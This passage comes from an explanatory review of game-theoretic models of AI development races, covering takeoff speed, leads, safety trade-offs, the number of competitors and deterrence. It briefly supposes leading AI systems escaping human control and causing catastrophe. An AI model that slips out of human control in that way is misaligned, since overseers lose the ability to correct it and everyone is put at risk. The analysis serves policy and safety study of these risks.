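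A few months later, Kokotajlo found a serious flaw in the original argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). The argument had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a highway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens when each project relies on its own discoveries. Public discoveries are like a strong wind that pushes both cars at once. If they provide most of the acceleration, the distance grows only a little and the second car ends up much less than three seconds behind.

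In the four-month example, if the leader's private AI systems make only its own research ten times as fast, it gets 40 months ahead, measured in progress at today's pace. If both developers get the same speed-up on the same day, the lead stays at four months of progress at today's pace, which the rival can now cover in 12 days. A fast takeoff therefore makes a lead more valuable only if the leader keeps much of the acceleration to itself. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough.

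Most real cases would fall between these extremes. In Gan's model, a follower does its own research and picks up from the leader about 10.6 percent of its remaining capability gap each month. Gan chose this rate so that a follower six months behind would take 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. That rate implies that 81 percent of the follower's progress initially comes from the leader. These numbers describe a scenario and are not measurements.

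Applying the same diffusion rate to the four-month example gives a rough estimate. The follower copies faster as the leader pulls away, because there is more to copy. With this copying, the follower fully automates its own research after about two months instead of four, when the leader is ahead by about 21 months of progress at the present pace instead of 40. Diffusion roughly halves the lead, which is still much larger than in the slow takeoff.

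Rivals could close the gap faster through theft. According to *Against racing to AGI*, companies in 2025 were generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Rivals can also use distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers.

However, stealing a model doesn't give a rival the chips to run it. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. A rival with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only a tenth as many copies of a stolen model to do research. It would progress at a tenth of the leader's speed if λ, the returns to research labour, is 1, or about a third if λ is 0.5. Gan's results also depend heavily on hardware,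 with a follower that has as many chips as the leader catching up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

States that cannot catch up might try to hold the leader back. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that they would consider sabotage and even missile strikes on data centers, and Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke pre-emptive action. This threat makes the prize less attractive, because the developer closest to winning it becomes the most likely target. A very fast takeoff would leave rivals little time to notice and respond, but rivals who expected one would have a reason to attack before it started.

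### Whether a lead would be decisive, and for whom

A 40-month lead in software does not automatically become a military advantage. *Against racing to AGI* uses the example of numbered levels of AI capability, where a state at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15 yet have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. The paper also describes the view that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons such as drones, which factories would still have to build. Chan and colleagues add that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Cyber operations have fewer of these delays, so a lead in software could matter there first.

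To benefit, the winner must also keep control of its own AI. *Against racing to AGI* accepts, for the sake of argument, that an intelligence explosion could quickly create a large gap between competitors. But it argues that developing AI so quickly and less carefully would also make it more likely that no human group controls the leading systems. In that case, none of the competitors would have a decisive advantage.

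The paper revises the payoffs of an AI race in stages to reflect its arguments. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| | Neither races | One races alone (racer, other) | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 each | 4, 0 | 2 each |
| After counting the risks of racing | 3 each | 4, 0 | 1 each |
| After doubting a decisive advantage | 3 each | 3, 0 | 1 each |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 each | 3, 0 | 1 each |

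The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas. In the third, a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its opponent holds back, but gains 1 by racing if its opponent races. The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in this row, but it is still the safer choice for a country that is at all unsure of its opponent. Only the benefits of cooperation, in the last row, turn the game into a stag hunt.

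Loss of control would have to become very likely to cancel out a much larger prize. With a prize of 100 and a 10 percent risk, the expected gain is 90. If a fast takeoff triples the prize, the risk must reach 70 percent before the expected gain falls back to 90. A smaller increase in risk can still deter a developer, but mostly by raising its expected loss from a catastrophe.

### How a slow takeoff can intensify racing

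A slow takeoff might instead make competition worse. If AI improves over many years, systems well short of superintelligence can earn a great deal of money. These earnings attract companies and investors who would not have joined a race toward a distant, speculative prize. They may also make spending on safety harder to justify. A small research lab might willingly spend an extra 10 percent on safety, but the managers of a huge company would have far more money at stake and shareholders to answer to.

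Recent investment fits this account. Chan and colleagues report that frontier AI companies are investing more capital, relative to the US economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program combined, although automated research has not yet set off an intelligence explosion. Many of the investors need not expect one, since they can see the revenue from products already on sale. The larger prize from a fast takeoff influences only those who expect a fast takeoff.

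In a slow takeoff, a company that pauses for three months as a precaution may lose customers and then win them back, but in a takeoff that lasts six months it might never catch up. A slow takeoff would also leave time for small accidents to alarm customers and regulators before AI became much more powerful, which could hurt careless developers.

More competitors could still raise the total risk, even if each is fairly careful. If two developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk is about 10 percent. With eleven such developers, it is 43 percent. To bring it back to about 10 percent, each of the eleven would have to use the extra time to cut its own risk to 1 percent.

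## How rivals trade safety for speed

A developer that goes ahead rather than holding back also decides how careful to be: how long to test a model before using it for research, how many chips to give to safety work, and how much of the research to leave to people. Each precaution uses time or computing power that could otherwise help the developer get ahead, so its willingness to take precautions depends on how close its rivals are and how much it minds losing to them.

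### A race in which safety slows a team down

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

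A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team builds a successful AI, the first team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's win. When e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability. The leader's payoff from winning equals its safety level, so it wants to be as safe as it can without losing first place. What limits it is the other team's temptation to overtake. A follower that accepts defeat can expect (1 − e) × the leader's safety. To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just below the leader's safety minus the lead, and this lower level is then all it can expect from winning. Overtaking pays if

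leader's safety − lead > (1 − e) × leader's safety

which simplifies to

leader's safety > lead / e

The leader therefore goes no higher than lead / e, and it never needs to go above 1:

leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and lead / e

This is the rule that Armstrong and colleagues give.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity is 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. The follower's expected utility from losing is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and it would have to cut its own safety below 0.3 to win, so it has nothing to gain by overtaking. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.6 instead, the follower could have expected 0.36 from losing but almost 0.4 from overtaking. With this lead, the leader can choose complete safety without giving the follower a reason to overtake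 only if enmity is 0.2 or less.

The leader always wins in this model but still takes large risks, because it has to stay ahead even if the follower takes as much risk as it is willing to. If neither team has a lead, neither takes any precautions, however slight the enmity between them.

### How takeoff speed enters

In the model, "enmity" is how much better winning is than coming second, divided by how much better winning is than a disaster. It does not measure hostility. In the letters used earlier, e = V / (V + D), which is also the highest risk a developer would accept if its rival would otherwise finish safely.

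A prize that only the winner enjoys therefore acts like higher enmity, even between companies that wish each other no harm. With a lead of 0.2 in each case, the rule gives:

| Earlier example | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer in a slow takeoff | 0.17 | 1 | 0% |
| Developer in a fast takeoff | 0.43 | 0.47 | 53% |
| Government that dreads a rival's dominance | 0.93 | 0.22 | 78% |

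This link between takeoff speed and enmity is an inference, since Armstrong and colleagues do not model how long takeoff lasts, but a later model supports it. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) argue that enmity can be high either because two states are already rivals or because the new technology brings a large jump in capability. They expect little corner-cutting in a race to build the next fighter jet, even between bitter rivals, because losing that race is only slightly worse than winning it. By the same reasoning, a fast takeoff would lead to more corner-cutting because losing would be much worse than winning.

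The table also assumes that the lead stays the same size. A fast takeoff can widen the gap in capability, and a leader with a lead of 0.43 instead of 0.2 could again choose complete safety. But precautions take time, and a leader that starts four months ahead has only about four months for them before its rival draws level, however quickly both are moving.

### More teams and more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues let each team's capability fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ, with equal probability. When µ is large, differences in skill are usually bigger than anything a team can gain by skipping precautions. They then compare three situations, in which teams know nothing about anyone's capability, know only their own, or know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

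| Teams and conditions | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, µ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, µ = 2, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, µ = 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 teams, µ = 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |

Risk rises with the number of teams in every column. When teams know nothing about capabilities, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the extra danger matters to the team only if it wins, so a team gives the danger less weight when it has a one-in-five chance of winning than when it has a one-in-two chance. When all capabilities are public, extra teams raise the risk by bringing the runner-up closer to the leader. The average gap between the top two shrinks from a third of µ with two teams to a sixth of µ with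 five.

More teams can reduce the risk, however, if teams know only their own capability and µ is large, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and about 1 percent with five.

Information about capability adds risk because teams can use it to judge when cutting corners will help. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether it needs to take chances. Once it learns that it is weak, it takes them. If everyone's capability is public, two strong teams that are close in capability both drop their precautions. Whether public information is worse than private information depends on the conditions, as the table shows.

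In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were close to the safest case, in which developers don't know even their own capability. Organizations knew their resources, but nobody knew how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. Frontier developers are now much less ignorant. They publish benchmark scores and can test each other's released models, although they keep their newest internal systems private.

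### When a small lead decides the race

In the model above, the team with the higher score wins for certain, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop this assumption for a race between two states. A state's performance is still its capability minus its safety level, but luck also plays a part:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × advantage in performance))

The parameter m measures how decisive the race is. A state with an advantage of 0.2 has a 55 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 77 percent when m is 6 and 98 percent when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

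Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small advantage has a larger effect on who wins. A state has a strong reason to give up some safety if even the smallest advantage settles the outcome, but little reason if doing so barely improves its odds.

Decisiveness also determines whether a race is safer when states know each other's capabilities. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close skimp on safety. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, making both capabilities public is safer than having each state know only its own if decisiveness, m, is below 6, and more dangerous if m is above 6. As a race becomes less decisive, two states that know they are close quickly become more careful, because cutting corners no longer wins them much. A state that knows only that it is weak changes its behaviour more slowly.

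Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were producing missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping to discourage the United States from competing. The real numbers were secret. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik's launch, by contrast, publicly showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked these cases to show how their model works, so the cases are not a test of it.

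Nobody can measure m directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states that expect rapid progress probably also believe that small leads are decisive, citing the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing results on fission. By 1942 the US government could forecast fairly accurately when a bomb would be ready. It then increased funding drastically and spent relatively less on safety.

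If they are right, developers that expect a fast takeoff will behave as though the race were more decisive and more hostile. These two effects compound each other. In the simulations, a highly decisive race can become almost as dangerous as possible even when enmity is low. This behavior depends on the speed developers expect, which may be wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress could add risk needlessly.

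The result about public information complicates the case for having developers disclose what their systems can do. Close to a fast takeoff, two companies might learn from a published measurement that they are almost level. But the model covers a single race in which the states cannot make agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information can play a different role when agreements are possible, because each side can make its own restraint depend on what it sees the other doing. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, summarizes a result from Fudenberg and Koh that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. Disclosure may therefore do more good as part of an agreement than without one.

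### How many firms are too many

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, ask how industry structure affects the same trade-off. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes its AGI less likely to be catastrophic but delays it. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

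In the model, achieving AGI has a positive expected value for a firm if there are fewer than a critical number of firms. With more firms than that, the expected value is negative, but they race anyway.

In an earlier example, a developer whose rival was going ahead regardless expected −80 from going ahead but −145 from holding back. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that firms in this position may as well take part and hope to win. This could help explain why some AI leaders warn of catastrophe while investing billions in the technology, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

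Whether extra resources make AGI safer also depends on the critical number of firms. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. Below the critical number, it also makes AGI safer, because firms can do more safety work alongside their capabilities research, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the danger in an industry with few firms and reduce it in one with many. It is hard to say which case applies to the handful of companies now at the frontier, because the answer depends on the chance of catastrophe, and the companies disagree about that.

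Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that several policies can help in some circumstances:

- Consolidation reduces the pressure to be fast. Dziuda suggests combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain, so that they have room for both safety and new capabilities.
- Commitment works through rivals' responses. If one firm can convincingly promise to move more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.
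- Public entry means a government-sponsored project that puts safety ahead of speed. It offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private firms to be more careful.

Public entry is the most surprising of these, since adding a competitor normally makes the race worse. It depends on the government project staying cautious even when it falls behind, which would be very hard for a government that feared a rival state's dominance as much as the one in the earlier example.

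The effect of one firm's commitment is also uncertain. In Gan's model of three competing companies, when one company adopts the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the risk reduction that a rule binding everyone would bring. Gan adds that rivals' responses depend on how the prize is divided, and that rivals will not necessarily slow down at all.

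### Why some models favor more rivals

Polborn, who wrote the AGI paper with two coauthors, had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about how the number of competitors affects safety. In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), a single developer is safest, two rivals are the worst case, and adding more rivals makes everyone less reckless.

Each player in that model chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but the loosest player's choice sets the chance of catastrophe for everyone. A player stricter than its loosest rival gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. All players therefore end up equally loose, at a level that depends only on the player who values winning most.

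When there are many players, a player that loosens its restrictions slightly is less likely to change who wins. If the gain from winning is a fifth of the loss from a catastrophe, Polborn's formula implies that the pressure to loosen restrictions is about a third lower with five players than with two. But if a small technological advantage almost guarantees victory, all players drop their restrictions completely, however many there are, even when the prize is tiny compared with the loss.

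The models disagree because they make different assumptions about who can cause a catastrophe. In Polborn's model, a player that adopts looser safety standards than everyone else raises the danger immediately, whether or not it wins, so it faces the whole increase however many rivals it has. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a careless team does harm only if it wins, so each additional rival gives it less reason to be careful.

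Polborn's model assumes that several companies can have dangerous systems at the same time, which may be more realistic in a slow takeoff. In a very fast one, the first company to finish could end the race, so only its precautions would matter. Extra rivals would then be more likely to make things worse.

Gan's results also depend on how danger changes with the number of companies. If the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same, each company races harder as more enter. If every company adds a fixed amount of danger, each may devote less of its computing power to capability research as more enter, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

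Gan also tries to measure how much the contest for first place matters. The inputs, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, are three companies, a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed, and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at that speed. A rule that held all three companies to the pace best for them jointly would stretch takeoff to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent. The contest explains 65 percent of the difference in risk, averaged over two ways of calculating it. The rest arises because each company counts only part of the danger it adds. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the contest's share falls to 44 percent.

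Gan assumed the 18 months, setting the strength of the contest so that competing companies would choose exactly that pace. The result for shorter takeoffs is more useful. If takeoff lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, no strength of contest makes the companies stop at the assumed level of research, which takes half their computing power. With the contest as strong as in the main example, they race faster than that.

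### Short races, long races and imitation

The models so far assume that each player works out its best choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which players in a population gradually copy the strategies that earn the most. Some players always follow safety procedures, some never do, and others start safely and then copy their opponent's last move. Unsafe players move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their earnings.

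In this model, the length of the race strongly affects whether safe or unsafe players take over. A benefit of 4 is available at each step, and a prize of 10,000 at the end. The prize is worth 100 per step in a race of 100 steps, but only 0.01 per step in a race of a million. With a 60 percent risk of a setback, unsafe players take over in the short race, while safe and conditionally safe players take over in the long one.

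A short race resembles a fast takeoff, in which the final prize matters more than revenue from products sold along the way. The model therefore leads to the same conclusion as the inference about enmity, but by different reasoning. It also conflicts with the earlier argument that a slow takeoff could intensify competition, partly because the number of racers in the model does not grow as the race gets longer.

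Even in a short race, unsafe development can benefit the players as a group. Suppose unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast. If everyone is unsafe, prizes arrive 1.5 times as often, so the group gains as long as more than two thirds of the players avoid a setback. Safety is therefore better for the group only when the risk of a setback is above 33 percent, but players do not settle on safe strategies until it passes 78 percent. Between those two values, everyone would be better off if all were safe, but imitation still leads them to be unsafe. Han and colleagues argue that regulation is needed in this range and could do harm at lower levels of risk, where it would slow beneficial progress.

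### An experiment with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people behave in a similar race. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each in the role of a company. The main analysis covers 338 people.

In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. A winner could then lose everything in a setback. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

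Over nine rounds, the expected length of the race, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 points. The last column below gives the expected earnings if both always chose Unsafe.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices from round 2 on | Expected points if both are always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 7 |

The researchers found no difference in how safely people played when the maximum risk was 60 percent and when it was 90 percent, though they had predicted safer play at 90 percent. People's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe, which the researchers had also expected it to do. Players did choose Unsafe more often when the maximum risk was only 10 percent, but the researchers added that group after the first results had surprised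 them.

The rules help explain why a high maximum risk did not deter people. Against an opponent who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds was enough to win the whole prize. Even in the 90 percent group, that choice carried only a 10 percent risk of a setback and raised expected earnings from 59 points to about 99. A player could therefore gain a lot from being slightly less safe than their opponent, as in the decisive races that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe.

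The opponent's last move was the best predictor of unsafe choices. In one version of the analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step ahead lowered a player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, so players who had fallen behind were more likely to take risks. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that the state of the race drives unsafe choices more than the level of risk or people's attitude to it.

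The evidence for an effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies, and much weaker than the evidence that players respond to an opponent's unsafe move. The effect of falling behind is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, which leaves out players' first-round choices. It also disappears for players who were themselves unsafe in the previous round. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions failed, and they caution that the patterns don't prove that one move causes the next.

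Neither the experiment nor the models can show how a real company would behave. A frontier developer has a board, investors, regulators, and employees who may object. It does not know the probability of disaster, and unlike the players, it can talk to its rivals. A setback in the experiment hurt only the winner, whereas the disasters that worry AI developers would hurt everyone.

The experiment also kept the prize the same for every pair, so it does not test whether people take more risks when the winner gets more and the runner-up less, which is the change a faster takeoff would bring. Researchers could test this by running the same race with different payments for second place.

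## When a catastrophe would strike every developer

In one prominent model, how bad a shared disaster would be has no effect on how careful developers are.

### How the disaster drops out of the comparison

Tan, a finance researcher, models the last stage of a race to AGI between two states. Either can deploy it, and each must decide whether to go first. The leader pays an investment cost, I. With probability π its AI stays under control and is worth V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state D. If the follower gets no share of V, the expected payoffs are:

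leader = π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower = −(1 − π) × D

The follower gains nothing from the AI but suffers just as much if it goes wrong. Both payoffs contain the same expected loss, (1 − π) × D, which cancels when a state compares them. Leading is better than following whenever π × V is greater than I, so a state deploys once

V > I / π

D does not appear in this condition. It does affect whether deployment is worthwhile compared with a world in which nobody deploys. By that standard, the leader only breaks even at

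V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Between these two thresholds, a state deploys although it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Suppose the investment is 10 and the chance of keeping control is 50 percent:

| Catastrophe cost, D | A state deploys once V passes | Deployment breaks even at | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 120 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 | 1,000 |

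If V is 60 and D is 100, leading has an expected value of −30 and following −50. If D is 1,000, the values are −480 and −500. Leading is better by 20 in both cases, so the states behave in the same way when the disaster is ten times as bad. Only the gap between the thresholds grows. (Tan's formal statement of this result subtracts the thresholds in the opposite order, which reverses the sign, but the accompanying text describes a widening gap.)

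This result is a special case of the condition for going ahead given in the background section. If the rival's AI would be exactly as dangerous, the developer adds no risk by going ahead, so the size of the loss does not affect its decision. But if the developer thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's, a worse disaster becomes a reason to hurry.

More safety research narrows the gap. Tan assumes that the chance of control rises with research time, quickly at first and then more slowly. If one year of research brings the chance to 50 percent, two years bring it to 75 percent and three years to 87.5 percent. With D at 100, the gap shrinks from 100 to 33 and then to 14. But the deployment threshold also falls, from 20 to about 11, because a safer AI makes winning more attractive.

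Even the break-even threshold is too low for the two states taken together. A planner who cared equally about both would count the catastrophe twice and wait until V reached 220 if D is 100, or 2,020 if D is 1,000. Counting the harm to people in other countries would raise these figures further.

Tan notes that the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of catastrophe, as the model predicts. This is weak evidence for the model, because leaders who thought a catastrophe unlikely, or thought the prize was worth the risk, would have done the same.

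### Why nuclear deterrence looks different

During the Cold War, the prospect of a worse war is supposed to have made both sides more cautious. Tan explains the contrast by changing the follower's payoff. A nuclear state that decides against a first strike keeps the peace, which counts as zero. If π is now the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, striking pays only when

V > (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

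With the earlier numbers, the prize must exceed 120 if D is 100 and 1,020 if D is 1,000. When the enemy can almost certainly retaliate, π is close to zero and the required prize is much larger. If π is 1 percent and D is 100, the prize must exceed 10,900.

The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* uses the same reasoning to conclude that mutual destruction is "merely a baseline condition" of the AI race.

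However, the nuclear threshold has the same formula as the break-even threshold for AI. The two cases differ because Tan assumes that if a state waits, the other side also waits in the nuclear case but deploys in the AI case. A government certain of an incoming nuclear attack would expect most of the destruction whatever it did, so the harm from war would have little effect on its decision, as in Tan's AI case. Conversely, an AI developer certain that its rival would hold back would have to count D in full.

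*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models mutually assured destruction as a stag hunt. Each side gets 0 if neither strikes and −4 if both do. A side that strikes alone gets −2, because the enemy retaliates, and the enemy gets −5. So each side prefers peace if it expects peace, and prefers to strike if it expects an attack.

The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued on social media that AI is nothing like nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but if AGI is as dangerous as safety advocates fear, building it is the same act as firing it, so a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that deterrence would work only if the chance of doom were well above 50 percent. According to the essay, that threshold is right only if doom is no worse than winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold drops to the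 10 percent given in the background.

Ash is right that a nuclear state can hold back and still threaten to punish an attacker, while a state that falls behind in AI might have no comparable threat. How much this matters depends on whether that state's existing weapons would still work. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that they would, because an attacker could not test a disarming strike beforehand and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or cut their control systems off from outside networks. If Fearon is right, the loser of the AI race keeps much of its security, and Tan's assumption that it gets nothing is too strong. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a false belief that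 AI is about to defeat nuclear deterrence could be as dangerous as a true one.

### When a second project adds to the danger

In Tan's model, the game ends when the leader deploys, so the states face only one deployment. In reality, a second developer might also start a dangerous project, which could make a catastrophe more likely.

Conitzer took up this question after an October 2026 event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, where participants disagreed about whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The background section described two versions of Conitzer's game, in which a developer gains 1 by going ahead. More generally, one project does expected damage of d (Conitzer's r) to both developers, where d combines the probability of a disaster with its severity. The table gives one developer's payoffs. Both get zero if neither goes ahead.

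| Expected damage, d | It goes ahead alone | It holds back alone | Both go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4, damage adds up | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3/4, damage adds up | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| 3/2, damage adds up | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 |
| 3/2, second project adds nothing | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

When the damage is 1/4, both developers go ahead and both end up better off. At 3/4, they are in the prisoner's dilemma described in the background. At 3/2, a developer that goes ahead loses more than it gains, even if it ignores the harm to its rival, so it holds back whatever the rival does. Here a greater expected disaster restrains developers without any trust or agreement between them.

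The last row has the same damage as the row above it, but the second project is harmless once the first has begun. This case is the stag hunt described in the background section.

Conitzer prefers a different story for this game. Two neighbors share a duplex whose builders may have used extremely flammable materials. Both like candles, but if the materials are there, a single lit candle will burn down both homes. Each neighbor would happily go without candles if they lived there alone. But if the other is lighting candles anyway, going without doesn't make the house any safer.

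It is odd that two sensible people would end up in this position, since the obvious starting point is a house with no candles lit. Conitzer's best explanation is that they got there gradually. They used to light tiny candles that gave off little heat, and one day the shops had only large ones. The danger has changed, but each still expects the other to keep lighting candles. AI companies likewise got used to everyone pushing ahead when the systems were much weaker. Conitzer thinks both the neighbors and the companies should be able to agree on the safer course, because the new danger has changed the game.

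Conitzer does not model the cases between full addition and no addition, so the following extension is an inference from those two extremes. Suppose the second project adds k × d to the damage, where k runs from 0 (it adds nothing) to 1 (it adds as much as the first).

- If the rival holds back, going ahead gains 1 and costs d. Mutual restraint is therefore stable once d is greater than 1.
- If the rival goes ahead, joining in gains 1 and costs only k × d. Mutual racing therefore stops being stable only once d is greater than 1/k.

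| k | Both gain from racing | Prisoner's dilemma | Restraint and racing both stable | Only restraint stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | never | above 1 |
| 0.5 | d below 0.67 | 0.67 to 1 | 1 to 2 | above 2 |
| 0.1 | d below 0.91 | 0.91 to 1 | 1 to 10 | above 10 |
| 0 | d below 1 | never | above 1 | never |

A rising d always helps restraint in one way, by making a promise to hold back worth keeping. Whether it can also end a race already under way depends on k. If k is 0.5, the race ends only when the expected damage reaches twice the gain from going ahead, and if k is 0, no amount of damage can end it.

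In the example from the background, going ahead raised the total risk from 29 to 30 percent. In that case k is only about 0.03, and racing stays stable until the damage is 29 times the gain. If two developers instead fail independently, each with a 30 percent chance, k is 0.7 and racing stops being stable when the damage is 1.4 times the gain. Companies that use the same training methods may share an undiscovered flaw, which would make k low.

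A fast takeoff would probably also lower k, because the first system to take off might prevent any other from doing so, whether or not people still controlled it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes this. In the discussion below the essay, its author accepts that the result changes if a loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe. In that case, restraint can be the only stable outcome throughout the upper range of risk.

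So a fast takeoff could both raise the expected damage and lower k. Developers would then have more reason to want a mutual halt, but a developer that expected others to continue would have less reason to stop alone.

### How sure a developer must be of its rival

Tan's result needs more than a k of zero. It also needs the developer to be certain that its rival will go ahead. Tan's payoffs make it possible to work out what happens without that certainty, although Tan does not do this. Let g be the chance that the rival will deploy if the developer holds back. Holding back then has an expected loss of only g × (1 − π) × D, and deployment pays when

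V > (I + (1 − g) × (1 − π) × D) / π

If g is 1, this is Tan's deployment threshold. If g is 0, it is the break-even threshold. With an investment of 10 and a 50 percent chance of control, the prize must exceed:

| Chance that the rival goes ahead | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20 |
| 90% | 30 | 120 |
| 50% | 70 | 520 |
| 0% | 120 | 1,020 |

The size of the catastrophe makes no difference only in the first row. If there is even a 10 percent chance that the rival will hold back, making the disaster ten times as bad raises the threshold from 30 to 120. A developer with a prize of 60 would deploy at the lower threshold and wait at the higher one.

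When D is 100, a developer with a prize of 60 deploys if it is more than 60 percent sure that its rival will. When D is 1,000, it has to be more than 96 percent sure. The worse the disaster, therefore, the less doubt about its rival it takes to keep a developer from deploying.

Fear of domination works in the opposite direction. Tan's follower gets zero if the leader keeps control, the same as if nobody had deployed. But a state might regard life under a rival's AI as far worse than the present. A state that values that outcome at −100 needs to be only 30 percent sure that its rival will go ahead when D is 100, and 87 percent sure when D is 1,000.

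Tan's first row may also be more realistic than it looks, because a rival that holds back this month may go ahead next month. A rival with a 10 percent chance of deploying in any month has a 92 percent chance of deploying within two years. A developer that sees no prospect of an agreement could reasonably assume that its rival will eventually deploy, and consider only who will be first.

### Models in which restraint can last

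Other researchers have reached a more hopeful conclusion, and Tan attributes the difference to timing. Abraham and colleagues describe countries deciding whether to start accelerating. In Tan's model, the race is already under way, and each player assumes the other will accelerate.

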